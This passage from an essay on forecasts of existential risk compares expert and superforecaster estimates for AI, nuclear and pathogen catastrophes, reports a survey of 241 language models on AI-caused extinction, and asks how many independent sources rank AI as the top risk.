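| Catastrophe, AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction, natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |
| Extinction, nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
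| Extinction, AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction, engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The experts and superforecasters nearly agree on risks with many past events. Karger takes this as evidence that experts don't give high estimates for everything. The gap is wider for events with no past record, whatever the cause, though AI experts stand out on catastrophe but not on extinction.

This is some evidence against the idea that AI ranks first only because AI experts are especially anxious. It doesn't rule out selection bias, because the organisers recruited the nuclear and biological experts through the same channels and may have found unusually worried people in every field.

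For nuclear weapons, we can also compare specialists with experts in other fields. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports a median of 8% for a nuclear catastrophe in both groups. The specialists put extinction at 0.55%, about three times the other experts' 0.19%, so they thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely to leave no survivors.

If AI specialists overestimate the risk of extinction from AI by the same factor of three, correcting for it lowers their 3% to about 1%, still nearly twice the nuclear specialists' uncorrected figure. The two risks would be equal only if the AI specialists' estimate were five and a half times too high and the nuclear specialists' estimate were right. But a factor of three is enough to remove AI's lead over engineered pathogens, which the biological experts put at 1%.

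Researchers who study existential risk in general gave the highest median estimate of nuclear extinction among the experts, 0.7%. They also put the chance that a single nuclear explosion or attack would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030 at 9%, twice the nuclear specialists' 4.5%. Only five generalists and four specialists answered the second question, so the difference could easily be chance. Still, it is consistent with the suspicion that an interest in existential risk raises estimates at least as much as knowledge of the subject does.

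The institute's summaries don't allow the same comparison for AI, because they don't report how nuclear and biological specialists rated it. Those specialists did take part, and Grilo counts 163 forecasts of extinction from AI across the whole tournament. AI experts made 29 of these, fewer than a fifth, and superforecasters made 88, which leaves about 46 from other experts. The median annual risk in the pooled forecasts is ten times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons, and there were too few AI experts to have produced that result by themselves.

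### What 241 language models answer

Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers one of Grace and colleagues' questions, word for word. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 among the human researchers. When asked for the most likely cause of such an outcome, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers.

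Kauk denies that the models' agreement comes from independent judgements. The models learned from human writing, which includes published surveys of experts and perhaps this question with its results. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Developers also shape what models say about AI when they train them to behave well. Kauk warns that people who consult these models may come to believe in a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

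Two results are harder to explain as an average of what people have written. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for models priced at $0.03 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input to 13% for those priced at $16. When models reasoned for longer, their best estimates barely changed, but the top of their uncertainty range rose. Kauk wonders whether newer models are starting to understand their own abilities, but also suggests that they may increasingly agree simply because they share more training data.

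The models rated only AI, so their answers wouldn't show how it ranks against other risks even if the answers were independent. The four models that the Forecasting Research Institute tested in 2026 did forecast catastrophes from all causes, but they learned from much the same material.

### How many independent sources put AI first?

A standard formula shows how quickly shared influences reduce the value of extra opinions. Suppose *n* people each make an estimate with an error of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. Their average is then as precise as the average of

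*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With *r* at 0.5, the 241 language models are worth about two independent opinions. Even with *r* at 0.1, they are worth fewer than ten. Nobody can measure *r* for extinction forecasts, because that would require knowing the true risk, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

Seven rows of the first table put AI first or joint first, at least under some assumptions. If the correlation between the estimates in those rows were 0.5, they would count as fewer than two independent sources. Tracing who influenced whom gives a similar number.

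The 2008 survey, the 2015 list and Ord's table all came from people at the Future of Humanity Institute, so they count as roughly one source. The XPT's specialists provide two more rows, but the same people answered both questions. They also read a list of earlier estimates that included "1 in 10" and "0 to 10%", which match Ord's table and the 2015 list, so their forecasts are only partly new evidence.

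The XPT's superforecasters read the same list and argued with the same experts. But most came from outside effective altruism, had earned their reputation on unrelated questions, and put extinction from AI at an eighth of the experts' figure. Since they disagreed so strongly with the experts' numbers, they probably didn't copy their ranking. This makes their forecasts the best independent support for ranking AI first.

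The LEAP panel adds some evidence because its experts are a new and larger group. However, it has the same organisers as the XPT, and its published forecasts compare AI only with the total from all causes, so AI's first place is an inference from its share of that total.

Several other sources don't add to the count. The *Lancet* commission took its odds of extinction from the XPT. Carlsmith's report, the 2023 study of sceptics and worriers, and the surveys by AI Impacts and at Harvard covered only AI. Open Philanthropy also funded both Carlsmith's report and the 2023 study.

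By a fair count, therefore, two reasonably independent groups rank AI first as a cause of extinction or existential catastrophe: the researchers around the Oxford institute and the superforecasters. Readers who give the XPT's specialists or the LEAP panel some separate weight might count three. The count is lower for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, because the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first.
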